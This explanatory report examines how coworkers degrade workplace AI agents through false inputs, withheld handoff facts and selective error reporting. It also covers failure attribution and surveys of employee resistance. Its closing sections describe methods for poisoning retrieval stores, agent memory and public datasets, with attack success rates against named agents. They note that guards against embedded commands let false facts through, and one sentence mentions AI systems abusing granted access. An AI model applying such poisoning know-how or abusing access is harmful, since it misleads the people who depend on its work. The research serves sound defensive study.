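# Coworkers who deliberately degrade AI agents, and how failures are attributed

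## What it means for a coworker to degrade an AI agent

A coworker deliberately degrades an AI agent by doing anything intended to make it perform worse, or look worse, than it otherwise would. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out multi-step work by calling tools and acting on records, messages and files. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, notes that some firms now put such agents on the organisation chart, where they share a team's channels and take requests from several people at once. Human colleagues supply much of the material these agents work from, so a colleague with a grudge can spoil the work in ways that look like ordinary mistakes. There is little direct evidence about people who do this. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on insider threats, on how people treat robots and on debugging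 agents, and most of that research was done to answer other questions.

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in emphasis. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasizes independence, describing an agent as something that plans, adapts over several uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings with "little to no human oversight". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses more on an agent's parts, which include tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and scaffolding, the code that connects them to the model. The parts matter more for interference by coworkers because the agent may take in something a person wrote through any of its tools. If it relies on a stock table to know what is on a shelf, it can't check the shelf itself.

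An agent's trace is the ordered record of its inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs during a task. Engineers use traces for failure attribution, which means identifying which participant and which step caused a task to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses only the outputs. It represents a failed task as a sequence of them, h₁ to hₙ, each from one agent, and defines attribution as finding the step with the earliest error that caused the failure. A coworker who typed a false number beforehand does not appear in that sequence, so it cannot be used on its own to identify them. An investigator also needs provenance, the record of where an item came from, who changed it, when, and what later items drew on it.

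Security specialists call the danger from people with legitimate access an "insider threat". The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has studied such people since 2001. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider threat as the potential for a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way "that could negatively affect the organization". The guide's glossary reserves "malicious insider" for someone who intends harm. This category doesn't quite match deliberate degradation, because a clerk who wants an agent withdrawn may sincerely think the firm is better off without it.

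The insider who degrades an AI agent is a person, and the agent is part of what that person can access. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* uses the word "insider" differently, extending it to AI systems that abuse the access people give them. Established guides to insider threats barely cover the degrading of agents. CERT's list of scenarios ranges from intellectual property theft to workplace violence, and the closest entry is sabotage of information technology. The US cybersecurity agency CISA revised its guide in September 2026, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), its material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees.

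### Three channels

Suppose a parts warehouse uses an AI agent to reorder stock. Each morning the agent reads the stock counts a clerk has typed in, the clerk's handoff note and the supplier list, and orders whatever is running low. Its instructions also require it to compare the typed counts with the log from the handheld scanners and query any part where the two differ.

One week, the shelf and the scanner log both show 40 bearings, but the clerk enters 400. The agent never opens the log, so it orders no bearings, and the assembly line runs out. That same week, a supplier of seals phones the clerk to say it will close for two weeks. The clerk leaves this out of the handoff note, the agent sends the supplier its usual order, and the seals arrive two weeks late. The clerk then files two entries in the error record, one saying that the agent failed to reorder bearings and the other that it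 ordered from a closed supplier. Both entries are true, but the clerk files nothing about the false count, the phone call, or a delivery that the clerk put on the wrong shelf the day before.

The count of 400 is a corrupted input, meaning false or altered data, documents or instructions that an agent treats as genuine. The agent itself has not changed and reasons as well as before, but it is working from a wrong number. The trace records that number, so anyone who compares it with what is on the shelf can find the error.

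The closure went missing at the handoff, the point at which a task and the knowledge it needs pass between a person and an agent. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, explain why this point is fragile. System records are precise but hold only what someone has set them up to capture. The rest, including intentions and things people heard or noticed, has to come from people's own reports, and people forget. A telephone call about a closure exists only in the clerk's memory. If the clerk withholds it, an investigator who later reads the note will find every line correct.

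Selective reporting means recording some failures and not others, so that the error record misrepresents who failed. It doesn't alter orders or delay parts, but it misleads whoever later uses the record to decide whether the agent should keep the job. In the warehouse, it also completes the other two acts, because the clerk reports failures that the clerk helped cause.

### Conduct that resembles degradation

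The term "sabotage" often covers far more than these three channels. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* describes a survey by the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence in which 29% of employees had engaged in sabotage, which included skipping AI training, ignoring company guidelines and refusing to use the tools. Charles Radclyffe, a software founder whom ITPro interviewed, thinks much of this behaviour is a rational response to how employers introduce AI. Rational or not, refusing to use an agent does not alter its inputs, handoffs or record. The only behaviour in ITPro's account that clearly matches deliberate degradation is tampering with performance metrics so that the tools seem to underperform.

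Using unapproved tools is also a separate problem. An employee who pastes company data into an outside chatbot may leak it, but this doesn't directly affect how well the approved agent works. The agent might work worse indirectly if tasks done elsewhere leave gaps in the records it reads, but the employee would then have degraded it by accident.

Bad handoffs are also usually accidental. Bishop and colleagues cite research on junior doctors who relied on memory for patient information that took longer to look up, and so made more errors in preparing handovers. The finding concerns handovers between people in hospitals, but the same thing can happen whenever a busy person, such as a clerk at the end of a shift, has to pass on a fact that is tedious to check.

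Open protest is harder to classify. A clerk who announces that they will stop updating counts until management discusses the agent with the staff may intend the agent to perform worse, and a strict reading of the definition would include that. Protest should still be kept separate because it hides nothing. Managers know why the counts are stale, they can send someone else to check the shelf, and nobody will think the agent caused the resulting shortage. A protester who keeps entering counts but falsifies them is no longer engaged in open protest.

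Authorised testing can involve the same acts that a saboteur would choose, but the tester has documented permission. In *CoworkerBench*, language models play 482 coworkers across 100 workday tasks, and Barres and colleagues made them expressive enough to "press, withhold and refuse". An organisation does something similar on a smaller scale when it plants a false count to see whether its agent checks the scanner log.

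An observer therefore often cannot classify an act by looking at it. The closure may be missing from the handoff note because the clerk forgot it, assumed that the supplier had also emailed the agent, was asked by a tester to leave it out, or wanted the agent to fail. Self-protection is another possible motive. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, point out that workers begin to withhold knowledge when they expect an employer to reuse it against them. A clerk who keeps supplier gossip private to remain worth employing can foresee that the agent will do worse without aiming for that result. On the definition used here, the clerk has withheld knowledge but has not deliberately degraded the agent, even if the agent then sends an order to a closed factory.

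Investigators may not even know who acted. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malicious intent from a simple mistake or a compromised account. An entry of 400 under the clerk's login shows that somebody used the login, but not necessarily the clerk. Until someone establishes intent, "false count" and "missing information" are safer descriptions than "sabotage" because they are accurate whether or not the act was deliberate.

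### Four questions about one failure

When the bearings run out, a manager is likely to ask whose fault it was. That question combines at least four others: what caused the failure, who fell short of a duty, who intended harm, and who gets blamed. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws related distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who separated causal responsibility, the responsibilities of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. For a degraded agent, it helps to consider intent separately and to treat blame as something people assign, whether or not anyone deserves it.

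**Cause.** The bearings ran out because of the false count and the skipped comparison. If either had been corrected, the order would have gone out. Porter and colleagues require only that an act be *a* cause, so an investigator doesn't have to settle which cause mattered most. Researchers who debug agents usually want to find a single decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They can look for it by counterfactual replay, rerunning the task from a saved point with one thing changed. In the warehouse, the decisive step is the clerk's entry, if the trace includes that entry as a step. But "decisive" here means earliest, and a manager who took it to mean "solely at fault" would excuse the agent for skipping a check it was supposed to make. *DeFA* (2026), which presents a method for attributing agents' failures, usefully requires an investigator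 to examine what information a step received, how the step used it, and what happened afterwards. The agent received the count of 400 and used it without looking at the log.

The clerk had a duty to enter true counts, and the agent had a required check to perform. An agent fault is a failure to do what the agent could and should have done with the inputs it had, including such checks. Barres and colleagues make "could and should" more precise by counting a failure against an agent only if, among other conditions, the agent could have known what was expected and could have achieved it, and the situation in question really arose. All three conditions hold for the bearings, because the instruction was explicit, the agent could read the log, and the log contained the mismatch. The first condition fails for the seals, because nothing the agent could read mentioned a closure. So only the bearings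 entry in the clerk's error record describes an agent fault, although the two entries read alike.

Porter and colleagues would add that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. If so, responsibility for the skipped comparison traces back to people, such as whoever relied on a written instruction when a few lines of code could have blocked any order until the comparison had run. The clerk's duties also need checking. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI, lists ways a role's responsibilities can go wrong: nobody assigns them, two people hold the same one, or nobody communicates them. If no one ever told the clerk that supplier closures belong in the handoff note, then the omission caused the late seals but breached no assigned duty.

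**Intent.** This question may have no answer even when the first two are fully answered. The agent's trace records that someone entered 400, but a slip on the zero key would have produced the same entry. Intent can also exist without a failure. If the agent had made its comparison, it would have queried the count and the bearings would have arrived on time, but the clerk's purpose would have been the same. An employee's intent can also change. The Software Engineering Institute's *Our Research* describes most insiders as people who joined with no wish to do harm and became motivated later, after a series of stressors and a poor response from the employer. That account is based on attacks against employers in general, but if it also applies to degrading AI agents, a clerk who made an honest omission in March could make a deliberate one in June.

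Who gets blamed for a failure depends on psychology and office politics as much as on the facts, and experiments have produced mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people readily "blame the bot". In the paper's own four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, with no hint as to which member was at fault. They assigned the human member more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. No one in these scenarios was undermining a teammate, so the result applies only loosely to a warehouse clerk who sets an agent up to fail. It does suggest that the clerk cannot count on the agent taking the blame.

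An honest clerk may also be blamed unfairly. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a wider failure because that person's part in it is the easiest to see. Suppose the 400 really was a slip. The entry shows the clerk's name but not the names of the people who decided months earlier to let the agent order without an enforced check.

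## How often employees undermine workplace AI, and why

No published survey appears to measure how often employees deliberately degrade AI agents. The closest figures come from two surveys by Writer, which sells AI agents, and Workplace Intelligence. In the 2025 edition, 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. In the 2026 edition, 29% did, and the figure for Generation Z was 44%. Most of the behaviour counted in these figures would not make an agent work any worse. Probably no more than about a tenth of employees tried to make AI perform badly or look bad, an estimate based on a single sentence in the 2025 report.

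### What the two surveys counted as sabotage

Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025) surveyed 800 executives and 800 employees in the United States in December 2024. The employees worked in finance, human resources, legal, marketing, sales or customer support, and all of them already used generative AI at work. The employee sample therefore excluded people who refused to use AI at all, as well as workers in other kinds of jobs, such as warehouse clerks who enter stock counts.

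The most common act of "retaliation", at 27%, was entering company information into an AI tool the employer had not approved. Twenty per cent used forbidden tools, and 16% knew of an AI security leak and kept quiet about it. None of these acts deliberately degrades an AI system, though they can be serious breaches.

Writer also reports that "1 out of 10 workers" tampered with performance metrics to make AI seem to underperform, intentionally generated low-quality outputs, refused to use AI tools or outputs, or refused training. Only the first two could count as deliberate degradation. The sentence could mean that a tenth of workers did at least one of the four things, or that a tenth did each. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* takes the first reading. In that case, at most a tenth of the sample (80 people) tampered with metrics or generated low-quality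 outputs, and probably fewer, because some people will only have refused. On the second reading, the share could be as high as a fifth, though the two groups would probably overlap a good deal.

Even "low-quality outputs" is unclear. In *Gen Z Sabotaging AI at Work So It Won't Take Their Job*, Wilkins describes the equivalent item in the 2026 survey as using poor AI output without fixing it. An employee who passes on a bad draft may be lazy or spiteful, but the AI wrote it without interference.

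The questionnaire would settle some of this, but Writer did not publish the question behind the 31%. It did publish the question about motives, which was "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" The wording implies that respondents are hostile to the strategy, so someone who had only pasted a spreadsheet into an outside chatbot would have had to choose a grievance to explain it.

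Many of the supposed saboteurs seem to have had no such grievance. In the same survey, 90% of employees said they were optimistic about their company's approach to generative AI. If 31% were sabotaging the strategy and only 10% were not optimistic about it, then at least 21% of employees, or about two-thirds of the saboteurs, were both sabotaging it and optimistic about it.

The second survey ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in several countries. Writer's press release (2026) gives three examples of sabotage: entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. But Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) also states that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, which is more than the 29% who admitted sabotage. At least 6% of employees had done the first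 thing on the list without admitting sabotage, so the 29% isn't simply the share who did the things listed.

The press release gives no separate 2026 figures for tampering or low-quality output, and journalists describe these acts differently. *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* (Smith, 2026) includes intentionally low-quality outputs but not tampering. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) mentions tampering with "performance reviews", while ITPro refers to performance metrics. A performance review usually concerns a person, so falsifying one would misrepresent the tool less directly than falsifying a metric.

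Descriptions of which countries the survey covered are also inconsistent. The press release lists the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany. The download page for Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) omits Ireland and Benelux and adds Australia.

The fall from 31% to 29% is weak evidence of a real decline. With samples of 800 and 1,200, a gap of that size could be due to chance, and the first survey covered only Americans. The figure for young workers has not clearly risen either. The 41% that Writer reported in 2025 was for Millennials and Generation Z together, against 23% of older employees, so it can't be compared directly with the 44% for Generation Z alone.

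All of these answers are self-reported, which could bias the results in either direction. Some people will hide misconduct from any survey. Others answer carelessly, which distorts estimates of rare behaviours most. If 3% of respondents tick every box, they hardly affect a result of 90%, but they make up almost a third of a result of 10%.

Writer also has a commercial interest in the subject. TechCentral, a South African news site, advises readers to remember this when a vendor's research concludes that executives should adopt AI faster. The 2026 report, as Wilkins quotes it, suggests that organisations can ease some employees' concerns by "investing in higher-quality AI platforms and partners", which is what Writer offers. This interest gives the company a reason to prefer a broad definition and a dramatic word, though it doesn't make the numbers false.

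### Other surveys of resistance

Other surveys from 2026 mostly avoid the word "sabotage", but they have a similar problem with "resistance". Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, questioned 1,005 employed Americans in June 2026 and reported that half were resisting AI tools, including people who described themselves as "wait-and-see". A month later, Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* that half of workers were "actively resisting". Only 15% told Software Finder that they avoided a new AI tool unless they had to use it. The most common response, at 36%, was to try the tool while keeping the old way of working, which seems like ordinary caution.

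Surveys report higher rates when they ask about specific acts. In Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* (2026), 26% of respondents had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team, and 45% had avoided an AI tool and done the task by hand. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries, in which more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and completed work manually at least once in the previous 30 days, and another 33% had not used AI at all. These figures differ so much mainly because doing one task by hand in a month is a much easier criterion to meet than avoiding AI as a habit.

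Some employees pretend to use AI or to know about it. Thirteen per cent of Software Finder's respondents had pretended to use AI while doing the task manually. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.3% of 2,037 working Americans surveyed for the software company WalkMe admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% a year earlier. If a clerk quietly does an agent's task and the agent gets the credit, the record makes the agent look better than it is, and a company that studied only hidden hostility would miss this error.

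The research firm Gartner divides "AI sabotage" into three types, the Korean journalist Lee (2026) reports in *“일부러 AI 못 쓰는 척해요”... 전세계 직장인들 사이서 확산 중인 ‘AI 사보타주’*. Some employees pretend to agree, or pretend to be bad at using AI, and carry on as before. Some secretly use personal AI tools. The third type closely matches deliberate degradation: employees intentionally distort the instructions they give an AI system, or leave out data it needs, so that its results get worse. Lee gives no figure for how many employees do this.

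People who work with companies on AI give impressions of how often employees undermine it, but no counts. Jamie MacLennan, an executive at Telus Health, told an audience in Sydney that the company's research was finding "a significant number of staff" who were sabotaging AI strategies. *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (Human Resources Director, 2026), which reported the speech, gives no percentage. A data analyst in retail told Workplace Insight that outright sabotage was rare, and that teams more often underused features, went back to manual processes or ignored AI recommendations without a clear reason. Dean Furman, who trains South African firms to use AI, told TechCentral that resistance was "not usually widespread" and depended heavily on company culture.

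There is also disagreement about how much resistance harms employers. In Writer's 2026 survey, 76% of executives called employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future. When The Information surveyed 281 of its readers about AI agents, they ranked workforce resistance last among the barriers, below technical, security and organisational problems. The two groups answered different questions, and an executive can agree that sabotage would be a serious threat without thinking it is a leading cause of today's failures. The readers' ranking is more relevant because it concerned agents specifically and compared resistance with other barriers, though readers of a technology publication are not typical of the workforce.

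Gartner's position on worker resistance has shifted. Gartner (2025) rejected the executives' view that resistance explained why AI added so little value, and blamed rushed implementation. In its survey of 2,986 employees, 37% were not using AI available to them because their coworkers weren't using it. By late November 2026, according to Lee, Gartner was forecasting that employee resistance would keep companies from properly recovering about half of their AI spending by 2028. That estimate is only a forecast, and the earlier survey finding suggests habit and imitation more than sabotage.

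### The reasons employees give

Writer asked the people who admitted sabotage why they did it. They could choose more than one reason, and the 2025 percentages add up to 200, so the average person chose two. The table compares the five reasons that have figures for both years. The 2025 figures come from Writer, and the 2026 figures come from Angelo and ITPro.

| Reason for working against the company's AI strategy | 2025 | 2026 |
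|---|---|---|
| Does not want AI to take their job | 28% | 30% |
| AI has too many security issues | 28% | 28% |
| AI diminishes their value or creativity | 33% | 26% |
| The company's AI strategy is poorly executed | 22% | 26% |
| AI adds to their workload | 24% | 20% |

Fear for one's job was the most common reason in 2026, and most headlines led with it, but well under half gave it. The percentages are based on small groups, about 250 people in 2025 and 350 in 2026, so the order of the reasons could easily change by chance. In 2025, 28% complained that their company's tools were of low quality, 20% considered AI inherently biased and unethical, and only 17% said they didn't like change.

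Job fear is less prominent in surveys of wider groups. In Omni Calculator's survey, pride was the top reason for limiting AI use, at 39%, followed by distrust of its accuracy, at 33%. Among Software Finder's hesitant workers, 24% said their main barrier was distrust of the outputs, 19% a preference for their existing way of working and 18% worry about being replaced. But when Software Finder asked all its respondents directly about fear of becoming replaceable, 45% said it had made them less willing to use AI. Some people may have this fear but report it only when asked directly, because it isn't their main reason for limiting AI use.

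Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, told Lichtenberg why this fear is especially strong when employees help build an agent. Companies want staff to put their expertise into a shared memory that agents can use. Once the memory is good enough, Adika said, a manager who needed a team of ten may need only three, so the employees who teach the system most thoroughly do the most to make themselves dispensable. The same reasoning has led some Chinese workers to make tools for hiding their expertise.

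Furman described a quieter form of resistance, in which an employee finds that AI has cut a two-day task to 20 minutes and doesn't want the manager to find out, for fear of seeming less valuable. Hiding the saving makes the AI look less useful than it is, which is close to deliberate degradation, even though the employee may like the tool and use it every day. In Furman's experience, senior professionals such as lawyers and actuaries resist because they can't believe that AI could match their training.

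### How employees have treated workplace robots

Researchers have studied employees who mistreat robots, which have been in workplaces longer than AI agents. This research is only indirect evidence about agents, because people can block or hit a delivery robot in a corridor, whereas interfering with an agent usually means tampering with information. Still, the same grievances might lead to both kinds of interference.

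In *Robots in Organizations* (2008), Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi described fieldwork on how staff in different units of a hospital responded to an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum unit accepted the robot and worked it into their routines, but staff on the medical units resisted and mistreated it. The medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions, their corridors were busy and cluttered enough to stop the robot, and they felt that it took more effort than it saved. The units shared the same robot and employer, so neither can explain the difference alone. But the units also differed in their patients, pace, layout and social life, and fieldwork of this kind can't show which difference mattered most.

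A survey of 332 hospitality employees linked robots' perceived agency (how far they seem to think and act for themselves) to identity threat, the sense that something undermines who one is at work. It also linked both to service sabotage, in which employees deliberately spoil the service that customers receive. This sabotage directly harms customers and may not harm the robot. It is also unclear whether these perceptions lead to sabotage, since people who already resent their work may be quicker to see a robot as a rival.

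A time-lagged study, which questioned the same people on separate occasions, linked the risk employees saw in robots to fear and robot abuse. Spacing out the questions makes it less likely that one bad day affected all of a person's answers, but it can't rule out a common cause, such as a harsh manager who leaves staff both frightened and aggressive.

Another group of researchers conducted 36 interviews and sorted what they heard into types, including the "saboteur". Interviews can reveal behaviour that a survey designer would not have thought to ask about, but they can't show what share of employees belong to each type.

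A similar finding links employees' awareness of AI in general to counterproductive work behaviour. In this kind of research, "awareness" usually means a belief that AI could threaten one's job or career, and counterproductive work behaviour means any voluntary act that harms an employer or colleagues. That includes acts such as taking long unauthorised breaks, so the link cannot be used to estimate how many people interfere with AI.

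The surveys, interviews and hospital fieldwork make it plausible that fear of replacement causes sabotage, and the hospital study shows in some detail how it could. But the size of the effect is unknown, and to show that the fear is a cause, researchers would have to vary it themselves, which none of these studies did. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a workforce that an agent will not replace anyone, say nothing to the other half, and compare how accurately the two groups fill in the agent's records.

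### Relying less on AI when someone is watching

An experiment has shown that workers can also disregard AI without any hostility towards it, because they worry about how relying on it looks to an evaluator. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the economist David Almog hired 450 remote workers in the US through an online labour market to categorise images with help from AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide whose contract to extend. Workers followed the AI's recommendations less often, and performed worse, when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

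The workers knew that the evaluator had instructions to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI help, so ignoring good AI advice could only hurt them. Almog found that they feared relying heavily on the AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

Almog's experiment is stronger evidence of cause than any of the robot studies because it controlled whether the evaluator could see the workers' reliance on the AI. But the workers did a short image-sorting job judged by a stranger, and permanent employees with a familiar manager might behave differently. If the effect carries over, rejected recommendations would be hard to interpret as sabotage, since a worker could reject them either to make the agent fail or to look competent. Closer monitoring might also increase the rejections.

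In Software Finder's survey, 39% of respondents had felt pressure to appear engaged with a tool they rarely used, rising to 43% in organisations with at least 250 workers. Whether people exaggerate or play down their use of AI probably depends on what they think their boss admires.

### Misconduct or a reasonable response

Many employers and consultants see hidden resistance as misconduct. Aram Arslanian, who runs a leadership consultancy in Vancouver, told Smith that passive resistance is among the most damaging kinds because employees appear to comply while undermining the project. He separates "challengers", who ask detailed questions, from "detractors", who sow chaos and "probably shouldn't be in the organization". A warehouse clerk who falsifies stock counts is clearly committing misconduct, because colleagues run out of parts and managers draw false conclusions about whether the agent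 works.

The opposing view is that employees are responding sensibly to their employers' actions. Writer itself calls resistance "the rational response" when managers can't guide adoption and executives resort to threats. In the 2026 survey, 69% of executives said their company was making layoffs because of AI, and 60% planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use it.

Employees also have reasonable grounds to worry about their pay, although the evidence is mixed. Lichtenberg describes a study by Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo that compared 321 US occupations between 2015 and 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to the less exposed ones, with no significant change in employment. Lichtenberg also cites a literature review that found little sign of economy-wide wage decline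 in most datasets.

Complaints about the tools have some basis too. Only 24.6% of the workers in WalkMe's survey said AI works on the first try, and half had spent more time getting it to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. Keith Kirkpatrick, a Futurum Group analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), sees unapproved AI tools as a way for employees to make up for the shortcomings of the approved ones. Employees who break the rules to use a better AI are unlikely to be opposed to AI itself.

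The sympathetic reading fits better for most of the 29% or 31%. The most common acts involve using AI without permission, and most of the people who admitted sabotage in the 2025 survey were optimistic about their company's approach. The sympathetic reading fits the smaller group less well. Fear of losing their job may explain why someone falsifies a metric, and may make them less blameworthy, but the metric is still false. An employee can object to a bad tool by refusing to use it or by reporting its mistakes accurately. Deceiving the people who evaluate the tool needs a further justification, and the tool's poor quality isn't one, because honest reporting would expose it anyway.

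What an employer should do also depends on which motive dominates. A better agent should reduce interference by people who interfere because the current one is bad, but it may increase interference by people who expect it to replace them. There is a hint of this in the survey of hospitality employees, which linked robots' perceived agency to identity threat. Writer's advice to invest in better platforms addresses only the first group. Assurances about jobs are more relevant to the second. According to Lee, Gartner found that AI use rises by up to 24% when employees clearly understand their future role and feel sure of the value of their work.

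Some Korean workers have opposed workplace AI openly. In a survey of 169 union members at the National Health Insurance Service's call centres, which Lee cites, 78.1% said they tended to refuse their employer's demands to use AI, and 88.8% thought it would eliminate their jobs. In November 2026 the Korean Metal Workers' Union signed an agreement under which employers must notify the union before they bring AI into members' work processes or personnel management. If the union asks, the two sides must also agree on protections for jobs, training, safety and personal data before employers introduce the AI. The call-centre refusals would probably count as sabotage under Writer's definition, although the employer knows about them and they involve no false records.

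## Corrupted inputs

A false stock count looks as current as a true one, so the agent keeps using it. It may copy the number into orders, reports and its own notes before anyone checks the shelf.

### How a false item travels

Many company agents find facts through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) explains that a retriever converts the question and the documents into vectors, lists of numbers that roughly represent meaning, and returns the passages most similar to the question. A false passage about bearings can match a question about bearings as closely as a true passage does.

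Suppose somebody edits the warehouse's shared page of notes on parts to say that one type of seal is obsolete. The edit looks like any other. When stock of the seal runs low, the agent reads the page and sensibly orders no more. At the end of the day, it saves a summary to its memory, the store of notes it carries between tasks, and the summary lists the seal as obsolete. Two weeks later, a mechanic notices the error and corrects the page. But when a manager asks the agent to draft next year's parts budget, the agent consults its memory and leaves the seal out.

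The search software does little to prevent this. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests layered defences for retrieval systems, notes that a retrieval library does not track who owns a document or who may write to it. The surrounding system has to enforce those permissions, and it will usually allow an employee's edits. Repetition makes the problem worse, because two of the three layers in *TriShieldRAG* can fail if more than half of the passages a search returns are false. Honest colleagues could create such a majority by copying one false note into several other pages.

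The harm from a corrupted input depends on what the agent can do with its conclusion. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in computer clusters using runbooks, the written procedures engineers follow when something breaks. It considers an attacker who edits the source of the runbooks, such as a wiki with many editors, without touching the machine that runs the model. An engineer following the resulting advice at three in the morning might run a destructive command. The system could only give advice, so a person still had a chance to object. An agent with permission to run commands itself would remove that chance.

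### Why an insider's item is harder to reject

Research on poisoning, the usual term for planting corrupted inputs, mostly assumes an outside attacker. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes a realistic attacker as able to insert documents into a database but not to read or delete existing ones. An employee often has permission to do all three. An employee who reads the stock table every day knows what a normal entry looks like and, if allowed to overwrite entries, can replace the true value with a false one.

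The false item also contains nothing that most filters look for. Hiding a command in a document is a well-known way to attack an agent, so the first layer of *TriShieldRAG* rejects documents that carry instructions instead of information. *TriFleetRCA* uses the same kind of guard for its runbooks. An entry of 400 bearings contains no instructions, so this kind of guard could admit it even when working perfectly.

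*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested how models that write compliance documents respond to commands and to false facts. The models often resisted attempts to override their instructions or break the required format, but falsified facts succeeded nearly 100% of the time against most models and nearly half the time against Claude Sonnet, the most robust one. The paper attributes this to the attack's similarity to ordinary use, since it only tells the model that some information is wrong and needs changing. Employees send such corrections every day, and an agent would be useless if it refused them all.

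Attempts to make the models leave information out had more varied results, succeeding 27% of the time in predictive maintenance tasks and 78% in quality control. Gaps may be easier to notice in some documents than in others.

*ConfusedPilot* (2024), an early study of Copilot for Microsoft 365, already describes an attack by a colleague, in which one employee tries to corrupt the answers that the assistant gives to another. The name refers to the "confused deputy", a trusted program that an untrusted party tricks into misusing its authority. Copilot could link to the documents behind an answer, which helps a suspicious reader trace a false claim. However, a reader who opens the link and finds a plausible internal document may become more confident in the claim. The attacker in that study wanted to mislead a coworker, but the same false document could make Copilot look incompetent.

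Companies have some advantages over the open web. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* notes that many retrieval systems use sources known in advance, with limited write access. In such a system, only a few people could have changed a given record, and the company can ask them about it. How an item's source is labelled may also affect how sceptically an agent treats it. But proof of origin doesn't show that the content is true, since a digital signature on a false count proves only that it was signed with a clerk's key.

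### The indirect data poisoning experiment

*Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of the whole path from corrupted data to changed conclusions. It tested whether a stranger could change the conclusions of AI agents doing scientific research by publishing a corrupted dataset. The experiment involved no coworkers. The adversary was remote, the data was supposedly public, and the scientists using the agents were honest.

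The researchers chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of autonomous vehicles, and the effect of generative AI on motivation. For each, they took a genuine dataset and made two corrupted versions, one that contradicted what the original supported and one that exaggerated it. The corrupted versions included altered or invented data, and all came with misleading documentation. One researcher made the datasets and another separately wrote the prompts, none of which mentioned a dataset.

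The researchers uploaded the corrupted files to GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework, four sites where researchers share data. To avoid spreading false data, they kept the files private and gave the agents a search tool that made the files look public. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent worked on every topic with three prompts, which ranged from a neutral sentence to a detailed request for critical analysis. With two versions of each dataset and five repetitions, there were 450 runs in total.

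The agents retrieved the corrupted dataset in 84.22% of runs. In 223 runs (49.56%), false findings reached the results and the agent neither added a caveat nor detected the problem, which the researchers counted as full success for the attack. In another 9.78%, false findings reached the results but the agent added a caveat or partly detected the problem. Whether the adversary wanted to reject the original finding or exaggerate it made no significant difference.

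Agents flagged a problem caused by poisoning in only 27 of 450 runs (6.0%). They attributed it to faulty methods or reporting in 23 of those runs and to deliberate manipulation in the other four.

Codex was the hardest to mislead. The attack fully succeeded in 31.33% of its runs, compared with 55.33% for Claude and 62.0% for Gemini. Codex also flagged poisoning most often, in 11.33% of runs, against 4.67% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. But it still missed the poisoning in nearly nine out of ten runs, so recognising the fraud can't be the main reason it reached false conclusions less often. The attack's rate of full success ranged from 35.56% for autonomous vehicles to 68.89% for AI and motivation. The agents did best on topics whose prompts encouraged doubts about method.

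The share of runs with a poisoned conclusion fell from 61.33% under the shortest prompt to 26.67% under the critical one. This was because the agents retrieved the corrupted dataset less often and sometimes dropped it as unsuited to their planned analysis, not because they became reliably better at detecting poisoning. The protection would disappear if the agent had to read the record containing the false data.

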